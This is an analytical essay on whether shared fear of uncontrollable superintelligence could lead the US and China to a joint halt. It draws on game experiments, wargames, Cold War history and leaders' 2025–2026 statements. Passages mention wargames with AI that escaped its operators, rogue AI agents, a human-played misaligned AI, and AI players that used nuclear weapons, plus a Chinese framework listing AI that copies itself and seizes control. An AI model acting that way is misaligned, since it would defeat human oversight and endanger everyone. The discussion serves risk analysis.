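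A 50% risk is closer to the weak version of the argument than to the strong one. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports an experiment with a 90% risk, in which students began with €20 to €60. The players still divided the burden unfairly, although inequality might be expected to matter less when they stood to lose much more than the few euros in dispute. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, another study of the same kind of game, also found that the poor contributed disproportionately.

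Tavoni and colleagues found that students mostly kept their pledges and that groups were more likely to succeed the closer they stayed to them. Less specific messages can also help. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups of 3, 7 and 11 did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen. Talking helped players who already had a reason to cooperate, but Barrett and Dannenberg's students, who could also make pledges, broke them once the threshold was uncertain enough that they gained by doing so.

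### Stag hunts with two players

Experiments with pairs fit the US–China situation better in one respect, because neither player can rely on a third to make up for the other. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper and three colleagues had students choose between a safe option that always paid 800 points and a risky one that paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. The risky option corresponds to halting in the earlier models, and a player should choose it only if at least 80% sure that the other will too.

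After some practice with changing partners, both players chose the safe option in 97% of pairs and the risky option in none. Both chose the risky option 53% of the time when one player could send a message first, and 91% of the time when both could send messages.

An 80% threshold is high. In the earlier example with an even race, a state needs about that much confidence in its rival when the chance of losing control is 12%, and much less as the chance rises. Pedro Dal Bó, Guillaume Fréchette and Jeongbin Kim (2021) compared results from many stag hunts and found that people cooperate more often when they need less confidence in the other player. This supports the claim that greater fear of losing control makes a joint halt easier to reach. However, players didn't always cooperate even when the threshold was below 50%.

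The number of players also matters. John Van Huyck and colleagues (1990) studied a game in which everyone's pay depends on the lowest effort in the group, much as the safety of a halt depends on the least compliant state. Groups of 14 to 16 students soon fell to the lowest effort level, while most pairs who stayed together settled on the highest. A halt that only two states need to observe may therefore be much easier to maintain than one that needs a dozen, provided each of the two can see what the other is doing.

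Unlike these students, the players in the idealised AI race experiment mentioned earlier were racing each other, and their position in the race affected their unsafe choices more than the level of risk did. This is direct evidence that a lead still matters when everyone knows about the danger, at least if disaster is far from certain.

### Exercises with American and Chinese teams

Tabletop exercises use a story about the future instead of payoffs, and people who know the subject instead of students. In Intelligence Rising, which researchers began developing in 2018, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. They race to develop "radically transformative AI" and have to deal with catastrophic risks along the way. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises what three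 senior facilitators learned from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

The teams usually raced. American companies tended to side with the American government and Chinese companies with the Chinese one. The losing bloc often took military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. Teams sometimes agreed to slow down and focus on safety, but they struggled to trust each other and deception was common. Good outcomes almost always came about because rivals had coordinated.

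TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one session in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, which the moderator said had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

The lead clearly influenced what players did in these games. A team that was behind might attack because it feared domination or because it feared the winner would lose control of its system, and only the second motive fits the argument that nobody can win. Leads were also hard to keep. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, and theft of models or the methods behind them was among the most common events.

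Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that running the games made them more willing to accept China "winning", especially under an agreement that guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. They came to see such guarantees, for both democratic and non-democratic governments, as critical to success. In terms of the earlier models, a guarantee lowers *L*, the loss from defeat, which makes a lead less important even if no one's views on alignment change.

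RAND's exercises provide more direct evidence about belief. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six games in which players advised an American president. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company claimed to have achieved it and wanted government support. Those who stressed the danger to humanity were inclined to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it, while those who worried more about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's.

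As the argument predicts, players who feared AI more than defeat cared less about the lead. But those who already favoured cooperation with China may also have been readier to stress AI's risks. Nobody played China, so the exercise can't show whether Beijing would have accepted.

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes another six RAND games in which players again formed an American security council. Cyberattacks hit American industry and Taiwan soon after China developed a powerful AI system for software work. Players couldn't tell whether the attacks came from the Chinese state, an AI that had escaped its operators, or someone else. Many wanted to sabotage the Chinese system while they still had access to Chinese networks, because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power. If a real AI escaped, the rival government might at first see it as an attack, and the two sides would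 then have no shared disaster to discuss.

RAND has also run games in which loss of control has clearly occurred. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players in four games advised the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. These exercises are mainly about preparing for and responding to such a crisis, and they provide little evidence about whether two governments would stop in time to prevent one. A newer RAND game, Breakwater, introduced in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), deals with an earlier stage and examines how beliefs about AI progress affect each side's willingness to attack the other's projects.

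### Students, experts and governments

The students in these experiments risked losing €40, far less than leaders who might lose their countries. Milinski nevertheless argues that the collective-risk game captures the basic interaction at climate negotiations, complicated as those are, according to the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* The experiments are most convincing when they test a prediction about what changes behaviour, as Barrett and Dannenberg did with the width of the range. The success rates are a poor guide to how governments would behave, since modest changes in the rules can shift the rates a great deal. At the same 50% risk, one group in ten succeeded in Milinski's experiment and five in ten in Tavoni's, where the computer had already paid part of the required amount.

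Governments also act on behalf of other people. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes a collective-risk experiment with 630 students, some of whom chose representatives to play for them. These students tended to elect selfish players, who steadily gave less than their share. This tough bargaining did little harm because fairer players made up most of the difference. If two states agree to stop developing superintelligence and one continues, nobody can compensate for it.

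The players in tabletop exercises are closer to real advisers, but they have very little time. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes RAND games on domestic unrest that lasted two hours each and included former federal officials. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler recalls an exercise in which each half-hour round represented several months. He played the misaligned AI and points out that a real superintelligence would have had better plans than his.

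The Chinese teams in such games may also act differently from the real Chinese government. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a report on a simulated conflict over Taiwan, warns that Americans played the Chinese team and may have assumed that Beijing thinks as they do.

Organisers can also determine the result without meaning to. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a war game between two nuclear powers, with AI models as the players. The two sides avoided war twice, once after the organisers had given one of them extra nuclear weapons. When the organisers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, it used those weapons. The article criticises most war games for having too few runs and too many uncontrolled differences to show what caused an outcome. Telling the American team to "win the race", or opening with a lecture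 on extinction, can similarly determine the result of an exercise.

A better test would use many pairs of teams and vary only the size of the lead and how likely the players think a loss of control is. If the argument is right, the size of the lead should affect how teams behave when players think a loss of control is unlikely, and have less effect as their estimate approaches certainty.

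## What states did when they shared a fear of catastrophe

American and Soviet leaders faced several dangers that threatened both their countries, and they had far more at stake than the players in any experiment. Nuclear winter is the closest parallel to an uncontrollable superintelligence, because it meant a state could win a nuclear war and still be destroyed.

### Nuclear winter

In 1983, the American scientists Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan published a study, known as TTAPS after their initials, which calculated that a nuclear war could freeze the continents. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere and block out the sun. In many of their scenarios, land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C. They also thought that about 100 megatons, less than 1% of the explosive power in the world's arsenals, could cause months of freezing temperatures if used on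 large cities.

Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov reached a similar result in Moscow that year, according to *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023). In their three-dimensional model of the whole globe, temperatures fell far below freezing after they added 150 million tonnes of smoke, roughly what a third of the American and Soviet arsenals would have produced. Robock and colleagues estimate that the direct effects of a nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions of people, and that failed harvests could starve billions, including many in countries that took no part.

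Sagan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that winter that even if a surprise attack destroyed every enemy missile, the attacker would still freeze and starve. Ordinary deterrence depends on the victim's ability to retaliate, but nuclear winter would ruin the attacker even if the victim did not retaliate. If both leaderships believed this, neither could expect to win by building a bigger or more accurate arsenal.

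Scientists in each country brought the findings to their own government. Sagan published a popular version on 30 October 1983, just before a two-day conference in Washington, which Soviet scientists joined by satellite from Moscow. In December, scientists from both countries appeared together at a forum in the US Senate, and in 1984 Sagan debated nuclear winter before Congress, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took part in these exchanges and later advised Mikhail Gorbachev. The US government also ran its own studies. The National Security Archive (2022) has published several, including a 1984 Defense Nuclear Agency briefing on "atmospheric trauma" and a 1988 interagency study that projected severe disruption to food production.

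Other scientists soon challenged the early results. The TTAPS model represented a single column of air over the middle of a continent, so it left out the oceans, which store heat and would reduce the cooling. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported much milder effects, and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". Participants still disagree about how much the early results differed. Robock and colleagues count the climate scientist Michael MacCracken among those whose 1983 results resembled the Soviet ones, but MacCracken told Retro Report that the global modellers "didn't get anything like the result that Sagan was getting". In the 2000s, Robock and others used better models and found that the cooling after a large war would last more than a decade.

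Reagan and Gorbachev both accepted that nuclear winter was a real danger. In a *New York Times* interview in February 1985, Reagan said that according to "a great many reputable scientists" a nuclear war might have no winner. He recalled that volcanoes had brought snow in July in the 1800s, and said of nuclear winter, "It's possible." Gorbachev said in 2000 that the American and Russian models had been "a great stimulus to us". According to The World (2016), Gorbachev embraced the idea, while Reagan "talked about it a little bit".

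People who accepted the danger of nuclear winter still disagreed about what to do. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that its policy would remain sound even if the climatic effects were very severe, because a strong deterrent was the way to prevent a nuclear war. Rueter and Kalil, in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, found that strategists on each side used the theory to support what they already wanted. Doves used it to argue for arms control, while hawks used it to argue for missile defence, limited nuclear options and weapons that would do less damage to the environment. Critics suspected the scientists of doing the same, and Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) accused the theory's promoters of using it to sell the nuclear freeze and unilateral disarmament.

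The hawks found a gap in Sagan's argument. If a nuclear war that produced little smoke would spare the climate, a state could still hope to win one by using fewer, more accurate weapons that burned fewer cities. Similarly, a state that fears superintelligence can keep competing in AI until just before the point where it expects to lose control.

Robock and colleagues say that nuclear winter theory helped to end the arms race, and note that the world's arsenal has since shrunk by a factor of more than six. But they developed much of the theory themselves, and there are other explanations for the end of the arms race. Reagan had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He and Gorbachev jointly adopted the phrase at Geneva in November 1985 and added that neither side would seek military superiority. Gorbachev also had a failing economy to rescue,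 and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 had shown him what radiation could do.

The size of the cuts is also hard to explain by fear of nuclear winter. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was the first to abolish a whole class of nuclear weapons, but it covered only a few per cent of the two arsenals. The START treaty of 1991 still allowed each side 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules. Leaders who mainly wanted to make a nuclear winter impossible would have had to cut much further, and Robock and colleagues think today's arsenals could still cause one. Historians have mostly given the scientists' campaign little credit, although more recent work finds that it influenced the American debate and had an audience in the Soviet Union. The campaign probably strengthened a conviction that both leaders already held.

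The United States and the Soviet Union still cared about the balance of forces when they shared a fear of catastrophe. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish all their nuclear weapons, but the talks failed because Gorbachev insisted on confining Reagan's missile defence programme to the laboratory. Soviet officials feared that missile defences might let the United States strike first and survive the retaliation. If Gorbachev had been certain that any first strike would cause a nuclear winter, the programme should have worried him much less. Perhaps he feared an attack too small to cause one, or doubted that future American leaders would share his certainty.

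Nuclear weapons stayed under their owners' command, so leaders could fear nuclear war and still consistently keep building them. As Hunter Ash pointed out, building an uncontrollable AI amounts to firing it. The growth of nuclear arsenals is therefore weak evidence that leaders would build a superintelligence they feared. Firing a nuclear weapon is a closer comparison, and no state has done that in war since 1945. But fear of retaliation partly explains that restraint, and it would not help sustain a halt in AI.

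### Bargaining over numbers that no longer mattered

Long before the theory of nuclear winter, the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the other, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction. Both governments took this seriously enough to agree to stay vulnerable to each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which they signed in 1972, limited each country to two missile defence sites, with 100 interceptors at each.

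In the same negotiations, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the two countries haggled over ratios. An interim agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 2,358 land- and submarine-based missiles and the United States up to 1,710. American negotiators could accept the lower number because the agreement left out bombers and the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was ahead in both. Senator Henry Jackson objected anyway, and Congress asked for equal numbers in any future treaty. In 1974 the two sides settled on 2,400 missiles and bombers each, including up to 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads. Both countries added thousands of warheads over the decade.

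In 1974, Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, lost patience with his critics and asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" He also asked what anyone could do with it. He later retracted the remark, saying he had made it out of exasperation, and warned that if the United States dropped out of the race, future Soviet leaders might find a use for superiority.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, thought Kissinger had been right the first time. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), he argued that once each side could destroy the other whatever happened, extra weapons couldn't change the outcome of a war. In his view, leaders kept counting them because they still thought about nuclear weapons the way their predecessors had about tanks and battleships. He argued that a numerical lead had some political effect only because people believed it did.

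Later scholars reply that leaders had good reasons to seek an advantage, because mutual destruction was never guaranteed. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make this case in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), and Brendan Green makes a related one in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020). As an illustration, suppose a country has 1,000 missiles in silos and its rival aims two warheads at each. If each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target, about 40 missiles survive (1,000 × 0.2²). If better guidance raises that chance to 95%, only two or three survive (1,000 × 0.05²). Missiles on submarines were safer, but the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines. Green and Austin Long found that Soviet officials seriously doubted whether enough of their forces would survive to retaliate.

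Those doubts are a problem for Jervis, because they suggest that at least one side was responding to a real weakness and not just old habits. But they don't show that the United States ever had a disarming strike it would have dared to use. The armed services and their suppliers also had their own reasons for wanting new weapons, whatever the strategic case.

If Jervis is right, two governments could agree that nobody can control a superintelligence and still compare chip counts out of habit. The lead would then matter only until they thought it through. If his critics are right, a lead matters as long as someone can see a technical way to escape the shared danger. For nuclear weapons this was a more accurate missile or a better way to find submarines, and for superintelligence it would be a breakthrough in alignment, which only the weak version of the argument allows.

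Cold War fear also produced some agreements that did not change the balance of forces. War on the Rocks (2026) lists the hotline of 1963, the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987, and puts the AI-incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 in the same category. American presidents used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Such measures help rivals avoid a war neither wants, but they do not limit what either side builds.

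### The Soviet biological weapons programme

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States soon destroyed its stocks. One argument for stopping, described in The New York Review of Books, was that other states could copy the techniques American research pioneered. The main worry was therefore that cheap weapons would spread, so people could support stopping without believing that both superpowers would otherwise perish. Nixon also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, so he didn't need assurance that Moscow would stop too.

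According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971. A few months later, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. Britain had wanted the treaty to include on-site inspections and a ban on research, but the American and Soviet negotiators had removed both.

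The American lead mattered a great deal in this case. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the civilian arm of the Soviet programme, defected in 1992 and later testified to the US Congress. In *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, Alibek (1998) estimated that Soviet work had been about five years behind American work before Nixon's decision. After the United States stopped, the Soviet Union overtook it and built what he called by far the most sophisticated programme in the world. More than 60,000 people worked on it by the late 1980s.

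Some Soviet officials may have doubted that the Americans had really stopped, and American agencies had given them reason to. The FBI and the US Army used a double agent to send Moscow false reports that a secret offensive programme was continuing, and they kept doing so after Nixon's announcement, until mid-1971. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who thought the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme. But in 2014, after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers he obtained, which date from 1986 to 1992, contain no mention of it.

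Disbelief was probably more common at lower ranks. In slides posted by CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg reports that superiors told scientists at the military institutes, "US is doing it; your job is to defend the Motherland." Alibek came to think that the most senior officials had known the American halt was real. Leitenberg sees two other motives at the top: leading biologists wanted money for molecular genetics, and the halt offered a chance to gain a unilateral advantage. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, also stresses the biologists' ambitions, but notes that the official records of the decision remain secret.

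These motives have different remedies. If Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were cheating, visits to American laboratories might have changed their minds. If they wanted an advantage, they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and proof that the United States had stopped would only have encouraged them. The available evidence suggests that the leaders wanted an advantage.

The prospect of inspections on Soviet soil did have some effect. Leitenberg found that the Politburo began to discuss destroying its stockpiles in November 1986, because it expected a treaty on chemical weapons to bring in foreign inspectors. The military obtained repeated delays, and advanced research continued. In October 1989 the director of a Soviet institute defected and revealed much of the programme to Britain and the United States. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses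 internal documents to show how Soviet leaders then debated covering it up. Leitenberg concludes that without verification a state can cheat on such a treaty for 18 years. He adds that officials in a secretive state also lie to their superiors. Even a leader who sincerely agreed to stop work on superintelligence might therefore not know whether his own agencies had obeyed.

A state could hope to use biological weapons on a distant enemy without endangering itself, whereas an escaped superintelligence would threaten everyone. Soviet control failed in 1979, when anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, so the outbreak didn't spread further. But the Soviet Union also stockpiled smallpox, which does and could have spread back across the border. Alibek testified that his superiors considered the best agents to be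 those with no prevention and no cure. The danger to their own country evidently didn't stop them, though it was much less certain than the disaster in the strong version of the argument.

### The bomb that might have ignited the atmosphere

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the first atomic explosion would destroy the world. Its heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another leading physicist on the project, dismissed the idea almost at once. Arthur Compton took it more seriously, and his remark about Nazi slavery was about this danger.

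In one respect, the first atomic bomb resembled an uncontrollable superintelligence more closely than any later nuclear weapon did. If it had ignited the atmosphere, it would have killed its builders along with everyone else, even if nobody had fired it at an enemy. A lead over Germany would have been worthless if the physicists had found that ignition was certain.

They settled the question by calculation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after the first test, and their wartime reasoning was probably similar. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Most of the loss comes from hot electrons, which give off radiation that escapes through the transparent air. They expressed the comparison as a ratio:

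safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

A safety factor below 1 would mean that the fire could spread. Where they didn't know a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for instance, that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they collided with enough energy. Even so, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and it came that low only at around 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. They still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory in California calculated that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction.

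According to the writer Pearl Buck, Compton told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe disputed this. If her account is accurate, Compton was far more cautious than the governments in the earlier examples. In the formula from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a crossover of three in a million means that doom is more than 300,000 times as bad as victory is good, compared with nine times in those examples.

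The Germans had heard of the danger too. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would remain under control. Hitler "was plainly not delighted" with the possibility, but according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942 for logistical reasons. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, found no sign that the American physicists had even told their own political leaders about the risk. People on both sides worried about the same catastrophe, but the two governments never discussed it, had no common knowledge of it, and did not attempt a joint halt.

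The Los Alamos physicists did not need a joint halt because they knew enough about nuclear reactions and radiation to put a limit on the danger before the test. Nobody can yet calculate a safety factor for a superintelligence. If a project had to decide whether to go ahead with one, the people judging the risk might again be those who had spent years trying to build it, but they would have no equation to check their judgement against.

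## What American and Chinese leaders say and do about loss of control

The American and Chinese governments discuss AI with each other, whereas the American and German governments of 1942 never discussed the danger that an atomic bomb might ignite the air. By late November 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping had met three times that year and had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. But the argument that nobody can win requires both leaderships to believe that nobody could control a superintelligence, and governments can hold talks about AI without believing this. Outsiders can't observe what leaders believe, but they can work out how leaders with this belief would behave and look for that behaviour.

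### How leaders who held the belief would behave

If both leaderships thought loss of control was practically certain, three things should follow:

1. They would not fear coming second. They would dread a rival's superintelligence because it would escape, not because the rival would command it, and they would dread their own just as much.
2. They would make no effort to preserve or close the gap on the way to superintelligence.
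3. They would be open to a halt whatever the gap, and would not put it off until they had caught up or secured their lead.

The second sign is hard to interpret. A government could believe that nobody can control a superintelligence and still compete in weaker AI for growth and military strength. It might also deny its rival advanced chips for fear that the rival would build something uncontrollable. Restrictions on a rival are therefore weak evidence either way. How a government treats its own most advanced projects is better evidence, because a government that held this belief would stop its own companies from building a superintelligence, even while it was ahead.

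Leaders who think loss of control is likely, but not nearly certain, might show none of these signs. With the payoffs used earlier, a leading state that puts the chance of losing control at 20% still builds superintelligence unless it is at least 59% confident that its rival will halt. A government's record of racing is therefore strong evidence that its leaders aren't nearly certain of losing control, but only weak evidence that they aren't moderately afraid of it.

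### Washington

The Trump administration has treated AI as a race since 2025, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. The plan says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it calls for research on control. But it presents this research as work to do while pursuing "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance.

Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also cite a *New York Times* report from September 2026 in which he said that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails that month because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He thus bases how cautious the country can be on its lead, which he would have no reason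 to do if he thought nobody could win the race.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the AI diplomacy with China, has said more explicitly which danger he puts first. In April he said that Anthropic's Mythos model would keep America ahead, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. In June he named a Chinese lead as the greatest danger, Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September he told an event hosted by Breitbart, a conservative news site, that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes him saying that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter."

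Bessent would still have some of this concern if he believed superintelligence was uncontrollable. In a June speech on the US Treasury's website, he listed AI alongside semiconductors and quantum computing as industries that a country must be able to build for economic security. A Chinese lead in those industries would worry him even if nobody attempted a superintelligence. In the September remarks, though, he does not distinguish superintelligence from other AI, and someone who expected a superintelligence to destroy its builder would have good reason to do so.

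Bessent's language also suggests how much the administration dreads defeat. Taken literally, "no day after tomorrow" makes a Chinese victory as bad as extinction. The earlier formula gives these assurance thresholds for a leader with a 90% chance of winning:

| Chance of loss of control (*q*) | Defeat is as bad as victory is good (*L* = 1) | Defeat is as bad as doom (*L* = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.59 | 0.88 |
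| 50% | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.10 |

A government that shared Bessent's fear of defeat and saw a 50% chance that a superintelligence would escape would still build one unless it was at least 53% confident that China would halt. If it put the chance of escape at 90%, 10% confidence that China would halt would be enough to make it stop. Bessent's words are therefore compatible with considerable fear of losing control, but hard to reconcile with the strong version of that fear.

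On 10 November 2026 Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the new dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems (Treasury text, summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also warned the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development.

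Ten days later, after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Like Aschenbrenner, he sees the lead as a source of safety, which makes sense if the danger is a hostile person with a powerful tool but does not help with a system that nobody can direct.

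Trump made his fullest recent remarks on the subject at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen. The US government broadcaster VOA reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, which is his administration's name for AI. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and added, "We have to be careful." He evidently accepts that AI carries some danger, but he probably does not expect it to escape human control, since he considers it almost completely good and opposes rules that might prevent an escape.

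### Dissent in Congress

A few members of Congress come much closer to the belief. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in which he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared the essay and called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence." She said this couldn't wait until 2027. In the passage VOA quotes, she attached no condition about China or the American lead, as you would expect from someone who held the belief.

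Other legislators have asked for less. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a federal evaluation that covers loss of control. Support for the bill implies a fear that control could fail, but not a belief that failure is inevitable, since testing makes sense only if some systems might pass.

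Restrictions on AI can also come from people who have no view about superintelligence. State lawmakers are limiting data centres at a record pace, but their constituents complain mainly about electricity costs, water and noise. If such limits slowed American AI, an observer in Beijing who saw only the slowdown might wrongly attribute it to fear of superintelligence.

Wang's own position shows the risk of inferring belief from behaviour too quickly. He runs AI at a company that is trying to build superintelligence, yet he doubts that humans could control a very advanced one. In the essay he asked researchers to depart from the "default path", so he presumably thinks a better path exists. A government could likewise keep trying to build superintelligence while having the same doubts.

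### Beijing

Xi speaks about human control more consistently than Trump does. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy-making body, that AI brought unprecedented risks and challenges, and that China must keep it safe, reliable and controllable. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 he called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese account of his September meeting with Trump, which War on the Rocks quotes, affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control." In Shenzhen he again asked for coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

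Chinese officials are also aware of the specific fear behind premise 1. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework. The future risks it lists include AI that acquires resources on its own, copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans.

Xi's phrase that people must keep AI under control implies that they can, whereas the argument requires him to believe that a superintelligence can't be controlled. A leader who believed that would more naturally say that nobody should build one. Xi could be saying this diplomatically, since a ban on building superintelligence is one way to keep AI under human control, but he could equally be calling for better engineering.

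The phrase also covers dangers that have little to do with superintelligence. It echoes the two countries' 2024 agreement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China warned of miscalculation, escalation and damage to strategic stability, all of which can happen even when AI does what it is told. According to War on the Rocks, Beijing also thinks about AI partly in terms of the security of the regime and the Party. An official who asks for "control" might therefore want to keep software from launching missiles or spreading criticism of the Party.

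China's economic plans show a strong interest in the gap. The latest five-year plan gives AI a central place and calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development." This suggests that the government doesn't want to be second in technology generally, though the phrase doesn't refer specifically to superintelligence.

### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

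Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." Chinese policy gives this claim some support. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for AI adoption across the economy, including adoption rates for new kinds of AI devices and agents of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. By contrast, an official commission recommended in 2024 that the US Congress establish a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence.

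Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, head of the technology company Alibaba, described general intelligence as a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Companies can race without orders from the state, and the state could join them later. Published plans are weak evidence against a secret crash programme, because a government hiding one would publish much the same plans as a government without one.

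Chip purchases are harder to fake than speeches. According to Bessent, Chinese firms have ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, while China tries to build up its own chip industry. A state rushing to build superintelligence would probably buy every H200 it could. Preferring domestic chips slows AI development now but reduces dependence later, which suits a long competition better than a sprint. But Bessent is not a neutral source, and Beijing may simply distrust American hardware.

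Even if Rendall and colleagues are right that Beijing is not racing to build superintelligence, fear of losing control may not be the reason. Chinese leaders might doubt that superintelligence is near, lack the computing power to pursue it, or expect better returns from robots and factory software. If a chip shortage is holding them back, they could start racing once it ends.

Whether Beijing is trying to build a superintelligence still matters to Washington, whatever the motive. Evidence that it isn't could push an American government past its assurance threshold, even if that government's views on alignment stayed the same. Rendall and colleagues fear the reverse, that American talk of a race will persuade Beijing to start one.

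### The September agreement

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that concern had grown in both countries since April, when Mythos showed an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed that the two sides notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. The state news agency Xinhua described the exchanges in the New York talks as candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, China Daily, 2026).

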